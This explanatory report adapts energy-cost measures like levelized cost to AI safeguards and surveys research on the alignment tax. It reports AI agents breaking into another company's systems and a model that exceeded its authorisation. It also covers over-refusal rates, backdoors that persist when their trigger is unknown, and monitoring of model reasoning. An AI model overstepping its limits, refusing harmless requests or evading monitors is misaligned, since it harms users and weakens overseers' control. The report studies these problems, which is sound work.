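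Zhu also checked the capability scale behind these figures, which uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one standard correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated fall in price from about 53% a year to about 30%. A ranking is enough to choose the better of two models, but calculating a cost per point also requires accurate distances between scores. Safety benchmarks don't yet agree on the ranking.

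Capability is also easier to test than safety. An exam question doesn't get harder because models have improved, whereas attackers look for new methods when safeguards improve. A fixed capability score can keep its meaning for a few years, until models learn the answers or nearly all of them pass, but a fixed safety score can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak.

### Where a curve could work

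Roodman's method of fixing the result and tracking its price could give safety some narrow curves, provided that researchers hold enough else constant.

| Candidate unit | What has to stay fixed | What a curve could show |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges or tokens screened | Share of a set of attacks caught, and share of harmless requests blocked | Whether a filter is getting cheaper to run |
| Attacker hours | Type of attack, and the testers' skill and tools | Whether a dollar buys more resistance to that attack |
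| Benchmark points | The test and the target score, on a benchmark that doesn't track capability | Whether one behaviour is getting cheaper to train, until the test goes stale |
| Nines | The task, with no attacker involved | Whether accidental failures are getting cheaper to prevent |
| Harmful answers prevented | The number and kind of attempts | Little, since attempts respond to the safeguard |
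| Expected deaths averted, microdooms | One forecaster's assumptions | Nothing over time, though they can help a funder compare options on one date |

The best candidate for a unit of safety is a token screened at a fixed quality, because it is the only unit here that accumulates the way watts of solar capacity do. A developer could divide the yearly cost of its filters by the number of tokens they checked that year, then estimate a learning rate by comparing this unit cost with the total number of tokens checked so far. Attacker hours and benchmark scores have no obvious running total of production to use in such an estimate.

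Even this unit needs updating. A set of attacks from 2024 would be a poor test of a filter in 2026, but replacing it would break the cost series. Statisticians face the same problem when products in a price index disappear from the shops. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and link the two series there. A developer could similarly test one filter on the old and new attacks in the same month. That would keep the cost series going, but each link would add some error, and the curve would still cover only the harms that a filter can recognise.

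## Levelized cost and what it leaves out

Once analysts have a unit of output, they still have to decide which costs to count. A solar plant is expensive to build and very cheap to run, while a gas plant burns fuel every hour it operates. Neither the construction bill nor the running cost is enough to compare them. Energy analysts therefore use the levelized cost of electricity, which spreads all the costs of a plant over all the electricity it generates. Baumgärtner and Farmer write it for solar and wind as

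L = (I · C + O) / Y

I is the investment cost per kilowatt of capacity, and O is the yearly cost of operating and maintaining that kilowatt. Y is the electricity it generates in a year. C is the capital recovery factor, the share of the investment that the owner must pay back to lenders and shareholders each year, including their return. It depends on the return r that investors want and the number of years n over which the plant pays them:

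C = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A 7% return over 30 years gives a capital recovery factor of about 8%.

In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data for 2022, the average solar investment across countries was $985 per kilowatt and the average capital recovery factor was 8%. They assume that operation costs another 1% of the investment each year. A kilowatt of capacity generated 1.2 megawatt-hours (MWh) on average, so

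L = 985 × (0.08 + 0.01) / 1.2 ≈ $74 per MWh

About $66 of this pays for the investment and $8 for operation.

However, the mean of the national levelized costs in the same data is $97. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that the formula holds exactly for a single plant but only approximately for national averages, probably because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Suppose two countries both pay $985 per kilowatt at 9% a year, but a kilowatt generates 0.8 MWh in the cloudy country and 1.6 MWh in the sunny one. The formula would again give $74 for their average output of 1.2 MWh. Their actual costs are $111 and $55, which average $83, because the cloudy country's cost is further above $74 than the sunny country's is below it.

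Output per kilowatt varies between countries, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 MWh. If output follows a lognormal distribution, this variation alone would raise the average cost to about $87. The remaining $10 may come from inconsistent data, since Baumgärtner and Farmer took the national levelized costs partly from different sources than the components.

Levelized cost also depends on interest rates, which have nothing to do with the technology. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), a yearly comparison of US power plants by a financial advisory firm, puts the average cost of electricity from large solar plants at $53 per MWh if capital costs 4.2% a year and $83 if capital costs 10%.

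### When the power arrives

Levelized cost leaves out when electricity is delivered, which affects its price. Electricity is expensive to store, and supply has to match demand at every moment, so wholesale prices are high on a hot afternoon and low in the middle of the night.

*Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies* (Joskow 2010) illustrates the problem with two invented plants that have almost the same levelized cost. Power sells for $90 per MWh during 3,000 peak hours a year and for $40 during the other 5,760. One plant is dispatchable, meaning its operator can turn it on when needed, and runs 90% of the time. The other depends on the weather and runs 30% of the time. The table gives the weather-dependent plant's profit under three assumptions about when the wind blows or the sun shines.

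| Plant | Levelized cost per MWh | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Yearly profit per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | $58.1 | $465,360 | $7,680 |
| Weather-dependent, off-peak hours only | $57.1 | $105,120 | −$44,880 |
| Weather-dependent, 500 of its 2,628 hours at peak | $57.1 | $130,120 | −$19,880 |
| Weather-dependent, peak hours only | $57.1 | $236,520 | $86,520 |

A utility that bought from the plant with the lowest levelized cost could end up with the least valuable power. Joskow concluded that the measure overvalues wind and solar relative to plants that run around the clock. It probably also overvalues wind relative to solar, he found, because solar plants generate during the day, when prices tend to be higher.

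The value of a plant's power also depends on how many similar plants there are. Hirth (2012) explains in *The Market Value of Variable Renewables* that wind and solar plants buy no fuel, so in good weather they supply power at no extra cost and push the price down. Each new solar plant therefore lowers the price in the hours when other solar plants are selling. As a result, the cost of solar power and the value of adding more can both fall for years.

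Joskow compared a plant's cost with the value of what it sells. *System LCOE* (Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues, 2013) instead adds a wind farm's system cost, the extra cost it imposes on the rest of the power system, to its levelized cost. The system cost is hard to isolate because wind also saves the other plants fuel. Ueckerdt and colleagues therefore compare the average cost of the other plants' electricity with and without wind. If wind raises that average from €70 to €80 per MWh, and the other plants still supply 100 million MWh, the system cost of wind is €1 billion.

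The cost of integrating wind power into the grid can be divided into three parts. Profile costs arise because wind output doesn't follow demand. Other plants must stay available for calm days but run for fewer hours, so each MWh they sell has to cover more of their construction cost. When there is a lot of wind power, some of it also exceeds demand and is wasted. Balancing costs arise because wind forecasts are sometimes wrong, so grid operators have to keep reserves. Grid costs are the costs of building power lines to windy places and managing congestion.

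Ueckerdt and colleagues used a simple model with German demand and weather data, along with estimates from other studies, and found that the system cost rises steeply with wind's share of electricity. It is slightly negative at very low shares. At 40%, an additional MWh of wind power adds about €60 of system costs, as much as it costs to generate. Profile costs are the largest part, at about €30 per MWh when wind supplies 30% of electricity, compared with about €5 for balancing. These rough estimates assume that the other power plants have had time to adapt. Before then, the system cost is higher.

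### Corrected figures

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also compares a new plant's levelized cost with its value. It estimates what the plant's electricity and reliability would be worth to the grid, then divides this value by the levelized cost. A ratio above one suggests that the plant is worth building. In an example from EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026), a wind turbine costs $84 per MWh. Each megawatt of capacity earns $193,552 a year from selling power at prices that vary across nine periods, and another $9,000 for the small part of its capacity that the grid can rely on. EIA subtracts $2,429 for the reserves needed to cover the turbine's uncertain output. Divided by the turbine's annual output, the total is $76 per MWh, so the ratio is about 0.9 and the turbine would not quite pay for itself.

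Lazard keeps the plain levelized cost and adds a separate charge for "firming", or covering for a plant when it can't be relied on. The firm takes the share of a plant's capacity that the grid operator doesn't count on when the risk of shortage is greatest, and prices it at the operator's estimate of what new reliable capacity costs. The table gives the July 2026 results for large solar plants without subsidies, in dollars per MWh. Some totals differ by a dollar because of rounding.

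| Grid region | Solar's own cost | Firming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73 | 62 | 135 |
| Mid-Atlantic (PJM) | 86 | 37 | 123 |
| New York | 83 | 37 | 120 |
| Midwest (MISO) | 86 | 30 | 115 |
| Central plains (SPP) | 84 | 26 | 110 |
| California | 59 | 33 | 92 |

Before firming costs are added, Texas solar is cheaper than solar in every other region except California, but with them it is the most expensive. Lazard puts efficient new gas plants at $51 to $129 per MWh and concludes that renewables remain broadly competitive with them even after firming. It did not add a similar charge to the gas plants, though they also break down and run short of fuel. Lazard describes levelized cost as a benchmarking tool rather than an analysis of total system costs, and its firming charge covers only one of the costs that Ueckerdt and colleagues describe.

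### Why people still use the plain measure

Levelized cost is still used despite this criticism, partly because it is easy to calculate. An analyst needs only a few figures about one plant, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Ueckerdt and colleagues acknowledge that system costs can't be calculated from a plant's own figures. Calculating them requires market prices or a model of the whole power system, and no existing model covers everything.

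Plain levelized cost also works well for its original purpose. Joskow explains that regulators adopted it when utilities were monopolies choosing between plants that ran most of the time, such as coal and nuclear. Two plants that deliver power during the same hours sell it for the same price, so the one with the lower levelized cost is the better choice.

Leaving out the rest of the system can be an advantage when tracking a technology over time. Suppose a wind farm's levelized cost falls from €60 to €50 per MWh while wind's growing share of the grid raises its system cost from €20 to €30. The total stays at €80, so a chart of the total would not show that engineers had learned to build cheaper wind farms. A government that wants to know whether a subsidy is lowering the cost of turbines should look at levelized cost, but it needs the total to decide how many turbines to build.

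### The levelized cost of a safeguard

The same formula can be adapted to a safeguard such as a classifier that screens a chat service:

L = (D + M + R + F) / N

D is the yearly cost of developing the safeguard, M is the computation it uses, R is the cost of human review, and F is the value lost to false refusals. N is the number of exchanges the safeguard protects in a year. Versions of the safeguard are comparable only if they catch the same share of attacks.

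Developing a safeguard is an investment, so its yearly cost depends on how long the safeguard lasts. A solar plant may last 30 years, but new attacks can make a classifier obsolete much sooner. At a 7% return, $5.4 million spent developing a classifier works out to about $3 million a year if the classifier lasts two years and $1.6 million if it lasts four.

In an invented example, a service handles 10 billion exchanges a year, and the model's computation costs 1 cent per exchange, or $100 million in total. The developer spends $3 million a year on developing the safeguard and $2 million on review, and each false refusal costs the user 10 cents. The first version of the safeguard adds 23.7% to the computation and wrongly refuses 0.38% of requests. The second adds 1% and wrongly refuses 0.05%. These percentages match published results for two generations of one developer's classifiers, which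 a later section discusses, but the other inputs are made up.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Computation | 23.7 | 1.0 |
| Human review | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| False refusals | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| Cost per exchange | 0.325 cents | 0.065 cents |

Computation becomes about 24 times cheaper, but the total cost falls only fivefold. Development and review rise from 15% of the first version's cost to 77% of the second's. Another 24-fold cut in the cost of computation would save less than $1 million, or about 15% of the total. Development and review now set a floor of $5 million a year on the safeguard's cost, much as installation costs do for wind power, and the developer can lower that floor only by making one or both of them cheaper.

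The 10 cents per false refusal is the least certain input, because a refusal might lose one user a few seconds and another a day's work. It greatly affects the total cost. At $1 per refusal, the first version costs $66.7 million and the second costs $11 million. It has less effect on how much the total falls between versions. The total falls about 4.8-fold if refusals cost nothing, and however much they cost, it can't fall more than 7.6-fold, which is the drop in the refusal rate.

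The formula can also be written to separate the costs that don't depend on use from those that do. If h is the inference overhead, k is the model's own cost per exchange, f is the false refusal rate and v is the value lost per false refusal, then

L = (D + R) / N + h · k + f · v

The levelized cost can fall without any improvement in the safeguard. If the second version protected 20 billion exchanges instead of 10 billion, with the same spending on development and review, its cost per exchange would fall by 38%. If the underlying model became ten times cheaper to run, the first version's cost per exchange would fall by 66%, even though its overhead would still be 23.7%. A developer that wants to show progress on the safeguard itself should therefore report h and f as well as the total.

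A developer could also make its safeguard look cheap by assuming it will be heavily used. Joskow describes promoters of energy technologies who have assumed that plants will run more hours than is likely, which lowers the advertised cost per MWh.

His main criticism applies here too. The formula counts every exchange equally, but screening a request for a soup recipe prevents no harm, while screening a request about a dangerous virus might. Two classifiers could have the same levelized cost and average catch rate, even if one stops nearly all casual attempts but fails against skilled attackers and the other does the reverse. If skilled attackers are the ones who could cause a disaster, the first classifier is less valuable, like the wind farm that runs only at night.

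### The system costs of a safeguard

Like a wind farm, a safeguard imposes costs that its levelized cost leaves out. Nobody appears to have measured them together, so the figures here are again invented.

Delay is the easiest of these costs to estimate. A classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it may add a short delay. A tenth of a second across 10 billion exchanges a year adds up to about 278,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $5.6 million, almost as much as the second version's total cost in the example. But people may not notice a tenth of a second, and then the true cost is close to zero. Delay matters more for automated systems that call a model hundreds of times in a row, because the pauses accumulate. It also grows as a developer adds filters that run one after another.

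A false refusal can cost more than the value of the refused request if it drives the user away. If 10,000 customers who pay $20 a month cancel, the developer loses $2.4 million a year in revenue. Society may lose much less, since the customers will probably find another service that does the same work. If that service has weaker safeguards, though, their exchanges will be less protected than before.

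Misuse can also move to another model. Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and a user who runs such a model privately can remove its safeguards. Suppose that in a year a filter costs $6.5 million and blocks 1,000 people who are trying to do something harmful, but 600 of them then succeed with an unprotected model. The filter costs $6,500 per person blocked, but $16,250 for each of the 400 it keeps from succeeding. Climate policy has a similar problem, called carbon leakage, when a factory escapes a carbon tax by moving abroad.

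Wind's system cost depends on the rest of the grid and rises as wind's share grows. Displaced misuse similarly depends on what other developers do, but it may fall as more of them protect their models, because people with harmful aims have fewer alternatives. Each safeguard then prevents more harm for the same money. This holds only if the remaining unprotected models are much less capable, since a single one good enough for the attacker's purpose could cancel most of the benefit.

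A developer could measure some of these costs by giving a safeguard to a random group of ordinary customers and comparing their waiting times and cancellations with everyone else's. The experiment would not reveal displaced misuse, because that happens on other companies' models or on private computers. Estimating it would require comparing a whole system with the safeguard to the same system without it, as Ueckerdt and colleagues do for wind.

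## The alignment tax across model generations

Running a classifier beside a model adds to the developer's computing bill with every exchange. The effect of training the model itself to be safer is harder to see, because the finished model may be no more expensive to run but may do some things worse. The alignment tax includes this loss of performance as well as any extra money and time. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* gives a tax of zero as the best case, because nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned model if the aligned version performs just as well.

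The idea of an alignment tax dates back to at least 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that aligning a generally intelligent AI system would add significantly to its development time. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, in 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

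### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments to people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

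Researchers usually measure the performance tax in benchmark points, which have no price. Leike suggests converting them into computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at inference to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is "best-of-n", in which the model answers n times and a judge picks the best answer. Always using best-of-2 doubles the computation, so Leike counts it as a 100% tax.

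His next example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. But by the rule he applied to best-of-2, only the three answers after the first are extra, so the tax is 3 × 10% = 30%. In general, if a model needs best-of-n on a share s of its tasks, the tax is s(n − 1).

The conversion expresses the loss in the same unit as a classifier's inference overhead, but it doesn't work for every loss. A model that refuses a legitimate question may refuse it ten times in a row. Best-of-n also needs a judge that can recognise the best answer, which is easier in arithmetic than in legal advice.

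Leike's figures for the other two parts are rough. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size. The work from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

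The fall from nine months to three looks like learning by doing, but Leike warned against extending the trend because more capable models will at some point need different techniques. People can't reliably rate answers to problems they struggle to solve, so developers will need AI systems to help with the rating. The infrastructure for that was still under development.

The size of the tax a developer can bear depends on who uses the model. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. He mentioned OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, although the products also differed in other ways. An alignment team that uses AI systems for its own research could tolerate a much larger tax.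 If the research would otherwise cost 1% of the next model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that share to only 11%.

### Early measurements on small and large models

The first measurements, which Canale reviews in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), suggested that the tax was mainly a problem for small models. In 2021 Askell and others at the AI company Anthropic steered models with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and found little tax on large models. But on one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, they found a tax that didn't depend on model size.

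In 2022 Ouyang and others reported that training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback had lowered its scores on some public tests, including question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training reversed most of the drop.

The same year, Bai and others at Anthropic compared models of different sizes before and after training with human feedback. After the training, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (weights) did worse on tests without worked examples. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, so their tax was negative.

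Later work found that losses could be larger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and others in which training with human feedback made a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was averaging the model's weights from before and after this training. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even with such remedies.

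### The tax on reasoning models

The alignment tax returned with reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from Alibaba's openly available 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using two datasets. Each response in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain include long reasoning before the answer.

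They measured reasoning as the average score on three tests of mathematics and science. To measure safety, they gave each version 1,000 new harmful requests and counted the harmful answers.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
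| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests, about twice the rate of the original Qwen model.

Leike's method gives a rough estimate of how much computation it would take to undo these losses. Suppose repeated attempts at a question succeed or fail independently and a perfect judge picks the best answer. A model that scores 32.5% would reach 54% with two attempts and 69% with three, so getting back to 63.4% would take two to three times the computation, a tax of 100% to 200%. After SafeChain, the tax would be less than 100%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes and real judges are imperfect, so the actual taxes would probably be higher.

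Safety training took Huang and colleagues only ten minutes on eight chips for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain. Almost all of the alignment tax was the damage to the model, which a developer would miss if it tracked only its spending on safety training.

The results also varied between models. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model made from the same Qwen model, SafeChain lowered the score on one science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, SafeChain lowered the science score by only one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

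Huang and colleagues simplified commercial practice by putting all the safety training in a separate stage at the end. They suspected that the damage was smaller when the safety examples resembled the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), who include one researcher from the earlier team, tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, discarded restatements that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the result.

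Xie and colleagues used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. After training on the original DirectRefusal examples, it scored 18.5%. With the restated examples it scored 48.7%, so the loss shrank from 39 points to 9. The average share of safe answers on three safety tests fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With a second dataset the loss shrank from 37 points to 16, but with a third, STAR-1, only from 17 to 14. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, and they suspect that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

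### Methods that claim to remove the tax

Other researchers change the training procedure instead of the examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together and remove the part of each safety update that would damage reasoning. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and each step has a direction. If g_s is the step that improves safety and g_r is the step that improves reasoning, the two conflict when their dot product, g_s · g_r, is negative. In that case the method replaces the safety step with

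g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

For example, let g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so the corrected safety step is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This step no longer conflicts with reasoning, but its length has fallen from 5 to 4, so the model gains less safety from it. To limit this loss, the method also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training examples.

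Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax. They applied it and other methods to three sizes of reasoning model, and gave each version the same five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The table gives the average drop in score, in points, under each method, calculated from their results. A negative number means the model improved.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
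|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 examples | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Alpha-Align | 2.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| GRPO, with a single safety reward | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| SAVeR² | −1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

SAVeR² had the smallest tax at every size and the highest average safety scores. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that loss. Sun and colleagues also trained a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

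The larger performance loss was in false refusals. On tests made up of harmless requests that look dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before the safety training and 22.3% afterwards, even though the training included harmless examples to discourage such refusals. When trained without those examples, it refused 47.7%. The rate for ordinary requests would be lower. Still, a model that keeps its mathematics score but refuses more harmless requests has a performance tax that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

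Larger models didn't reliably have a lower alignment tax than smaller ones trained with the same method. The tax rose with model size for STAR-1 and Alpha-Align, and was highest in mid-sized models for GRPO. In 2022, Bai and others found that the tax fell as models grew, but they used different training and tests.

Another approach moves safety work into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers will more readily adopt techniques that are simple to implement, because complexity is part of the tax. Adding text to an existing dataset requires no new algorithm.

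### Delay and monitoring

Delays became a larger part of the tax in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

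Delaying a model's release puts it at a disadvantage because competitors keep improving. Roodman estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 47% a quarter, which works out to about 9% every two weeks. A model released two weeks late therefore competes with rivals that can do the same work about 9% more cheaply than on the planned date. If the delay lasts a quarter, they can do it for about half the price. These figures are only a rough guide to the harm from a delay, since customers don't all leave as soon as a rival is cheaper.

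These costs would be hard to plot on a curve. Each pause followed a particular failure, so a year without one might mean that training had become safer, or that a developer hadn't noticed a problem. Some of the time also went to improving security, which isn't alignment in the strict sense, although it delays the model for customers just the same.

OpenAI has also described a "monitorability tax", the extra computation used to make a model easier to monitor. Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and longer reasoning usually gives them more to go on. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. If it needs 20% more computation than the larger model to reach the same score, the tax is 20%.

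This tax gives developers a better chance of noticing when a model behaves badly but, unlike a safety dataset, doesn't change the model's behavior. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If that continues, developers will have to spend more to monitor models as well as they do now, or accept weaker monitoring.

### Whether the tax is negative

Some people think alignment will make AI systems more useful on balance, which would make the tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the traditional prediction of a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might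 also advance capabilities.

The survey shows that many researchers expect some overlap, but it doesn't measure a tax. The InstructGPT results are better evidence. Leike reports that people who compared answers to typical requests preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what they wanted. A pretrained model like GPT-3 only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions, which makes it less useful to customers.

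However, this result mostly reflects training for helpfulness. Leike points out that it doesn't account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which may add their own performance tax, for example by making the model refuse legitimate requests. Helpfulness training teaches a model to do what the user asks, and much safety training teaches it the exceptions. Developers often do both in the same stage with the same methods, so a single measurement of "alignment" can hide a performance loss from one behind a larger gain from the other.

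In reasoning models, better performance can come with worse safety. The training that raised the average reasoning score of Huang's model from 41% to 63% also made it more than three times as likely to give harmful answers. Restoring its safety then lowered its performance.

A comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes a similar argument about agents. An agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it may become more capable, because it catches its own mistakes. But checking whether the action is ethical as well as whether it would work takes slightly longer, so the ethics check still has a small positive alignment tax even if the technique as a whole improves the agent.

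The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Nearly any modern assistant has a negative alignment tax compared with a raw pretrained model, but probably a positive one compared with an equally helpful assistant that has no safety training. The second comparison is more relevant to a company deciding whether to skip safety work, because the company would still train its model to be helpful.

### Effort across model sizes

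Canale measures how much training it takes to correct a particular fault, and how this changes with the size of the model. His name for the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is the alignment burden, and he models it as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the model's size and a and α are constants for each fault and method. The calculation resembles Wright's law, except that size takes the place of cumulative production. The cost of pretraining also grows with size, so the important comparison is between α and 1. If α is below 1, correcting the fault takes a shrinking share of the developer's budget as models grow. If it is above 1, the share grows.

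He gave the same corrective training to openly available Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, he counted the training examples needed to bring the fault below a fixed rate. General knowledge scores had to stay within two points of where they started, to rule out fixes that damaged the model. He registered the method in advance, so he couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results.

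For answers that suggest a wish for power, wealth or self-preservation, α was 0.48, which means that a model ten times larger takes about three times as much computation to correct. For false answers to factual questions, α was about zero (−0.05), so the largest model took roughly as much computation to correct as the smallest. This was partly because the largest model started with a false-answer rate of 12%, close to the target of 10%, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, α rose to 0.57, and the margin of error was too wide to tell whether it was below 1.

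The advantage of size also seems to fade as models grow. If it does, a forecast based on small models would underestimate the effort that larger ones need. For the power-seeking answers, the estimated α at 72 billion parameters was close to 1, although Canale hadn't preregistered that analysis. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, α was 0.89, or 0.83 with extra runs, and he couldn't rule out 1 in either case.

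In another test, he planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the request contains a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour in models of every size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The number of examples needed to remove the backdoor therefore depended less on the model's size than on whether the developer knew the trigger.

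Canale repeated two of the tests on Qwen3, the next generation of the same family, with the same training. This comes closer than the other studies to applying one method across generations. At matching sizes, α went from −0.41 in the older generation to −0.53 in the newer one for false answers, and from 0.43 to 0.30 for power-seeking answers. Both changes were well within the margin of error. α also describes only how effort grows with size, so these results don't show whether the newer models needed less effort overall.

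Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compares the same two generations and reports a large improvement, but uses "alignment tax" for something else. Amin examined whether pretrained models that reason better are also more truthful. Among eight models in the Pythia family, reasoning and truthfulness had an almost perfect negative correlation. In larger models from several families, the two improved together. On Amin's measure of how well reasoning and truthfulness fit together inside a model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.025 and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.830.

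Amin credits better training data but acknowledges that other changes between generations could be responsible. None of this involves safety training, so it can't show what safety training costs. But it suggests that the starting point for safety training can improve without work aimed at safety.

### Two theories of how the tax changes

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats the tax as a problem in geometry. Inside a model, each request becomes a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Young assumes that the model represents abilities and safety as directions in this space, and that safety training can move the points only a limited distance B. The tax rate τ is the share of the safety direction that lies within the space of the capability directions. More exactly, it is the squared length of the safety direction's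 projection onto that space, so it runs from 0 to 1. The most safety a developer can gain without changing any capability is

B · √(1 − τ)

When τ is 0, safety and capability are independent and the developer gets the full B. At 0.25 it gets 87% of B, at 0.75 it gets half, and at 1 it gets nothing.

The tax rate has two parts. The first comes from overlaps that are part of the subject itself. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulative writing, since both require a sense of what the reader believes and feels. The second comes from crowding, as a model with limited space has to store unrelated things in overlapping directions. On average, if the crowded directions are random,

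τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

where τ₀ is the permanent part, m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, and d is the number of dimensions. Suppose that m is 400. With 4,000 dimensions, the accidental part is 0.1, and with 16,000 it is 0.025. But if the larger model also has four times as many such capabilities, the accidental part stays at 0.1. Growth reduces the tax only if capabilities multiply more slowly than dimensions.

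If Young is right, the tax would behave like the cost of wind power, with one part that shrinks and another that sets a floor. Unlike the cost of wind power, though, the tax would fall because developers built larger models for other reasons, not because they had learned to align them better. Young proposes checking this by plotting the tax on each task against model size, but he has not run the test. A tax that keeps falling comes from crowding, while one that levels off is permanent.

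One weakness of the theory is that the tax rate squares the overlap, so it is the same whether a capability points with safety or against it. By Young's own formula, if the two point the same way, training for safety also improves the capability, so a high tax rate doesn't always mean lost capability. The theory describes small changes and average requests, and Young expects the tax to be higher for protection against attackers, who look for the worst case. It also takes the safety direction as given, though deciding what a safe model should do may be harder than training it.

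Safety tax functions, introduced earlier, give the ratio of safety spending to capability spending that a developer needs at each level of capability. Some safety problems can be solved permanently. Others, such as computer security, return in a new form with each advance. Most are probably a mix of the two, where developers solve the main problem but have to keep spending something to apply the solution.

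The alignment tax may rise and then fall as systems become more capable. Weak systems need little protection. For more capable systems, developers have to pay for both protection and the research needed to provide it. Once people know how to build and protect the most advanced systems, the only remaining cost is applying that knowledge. Suppose a developer needs $10 million of safety work for $1 billion of capability work, then $2 billion for $10 billion, and finally $5 billion for $100 billion. Safety spending rises throughout, but the tax goes from 1% to 20% and back down to 5%.

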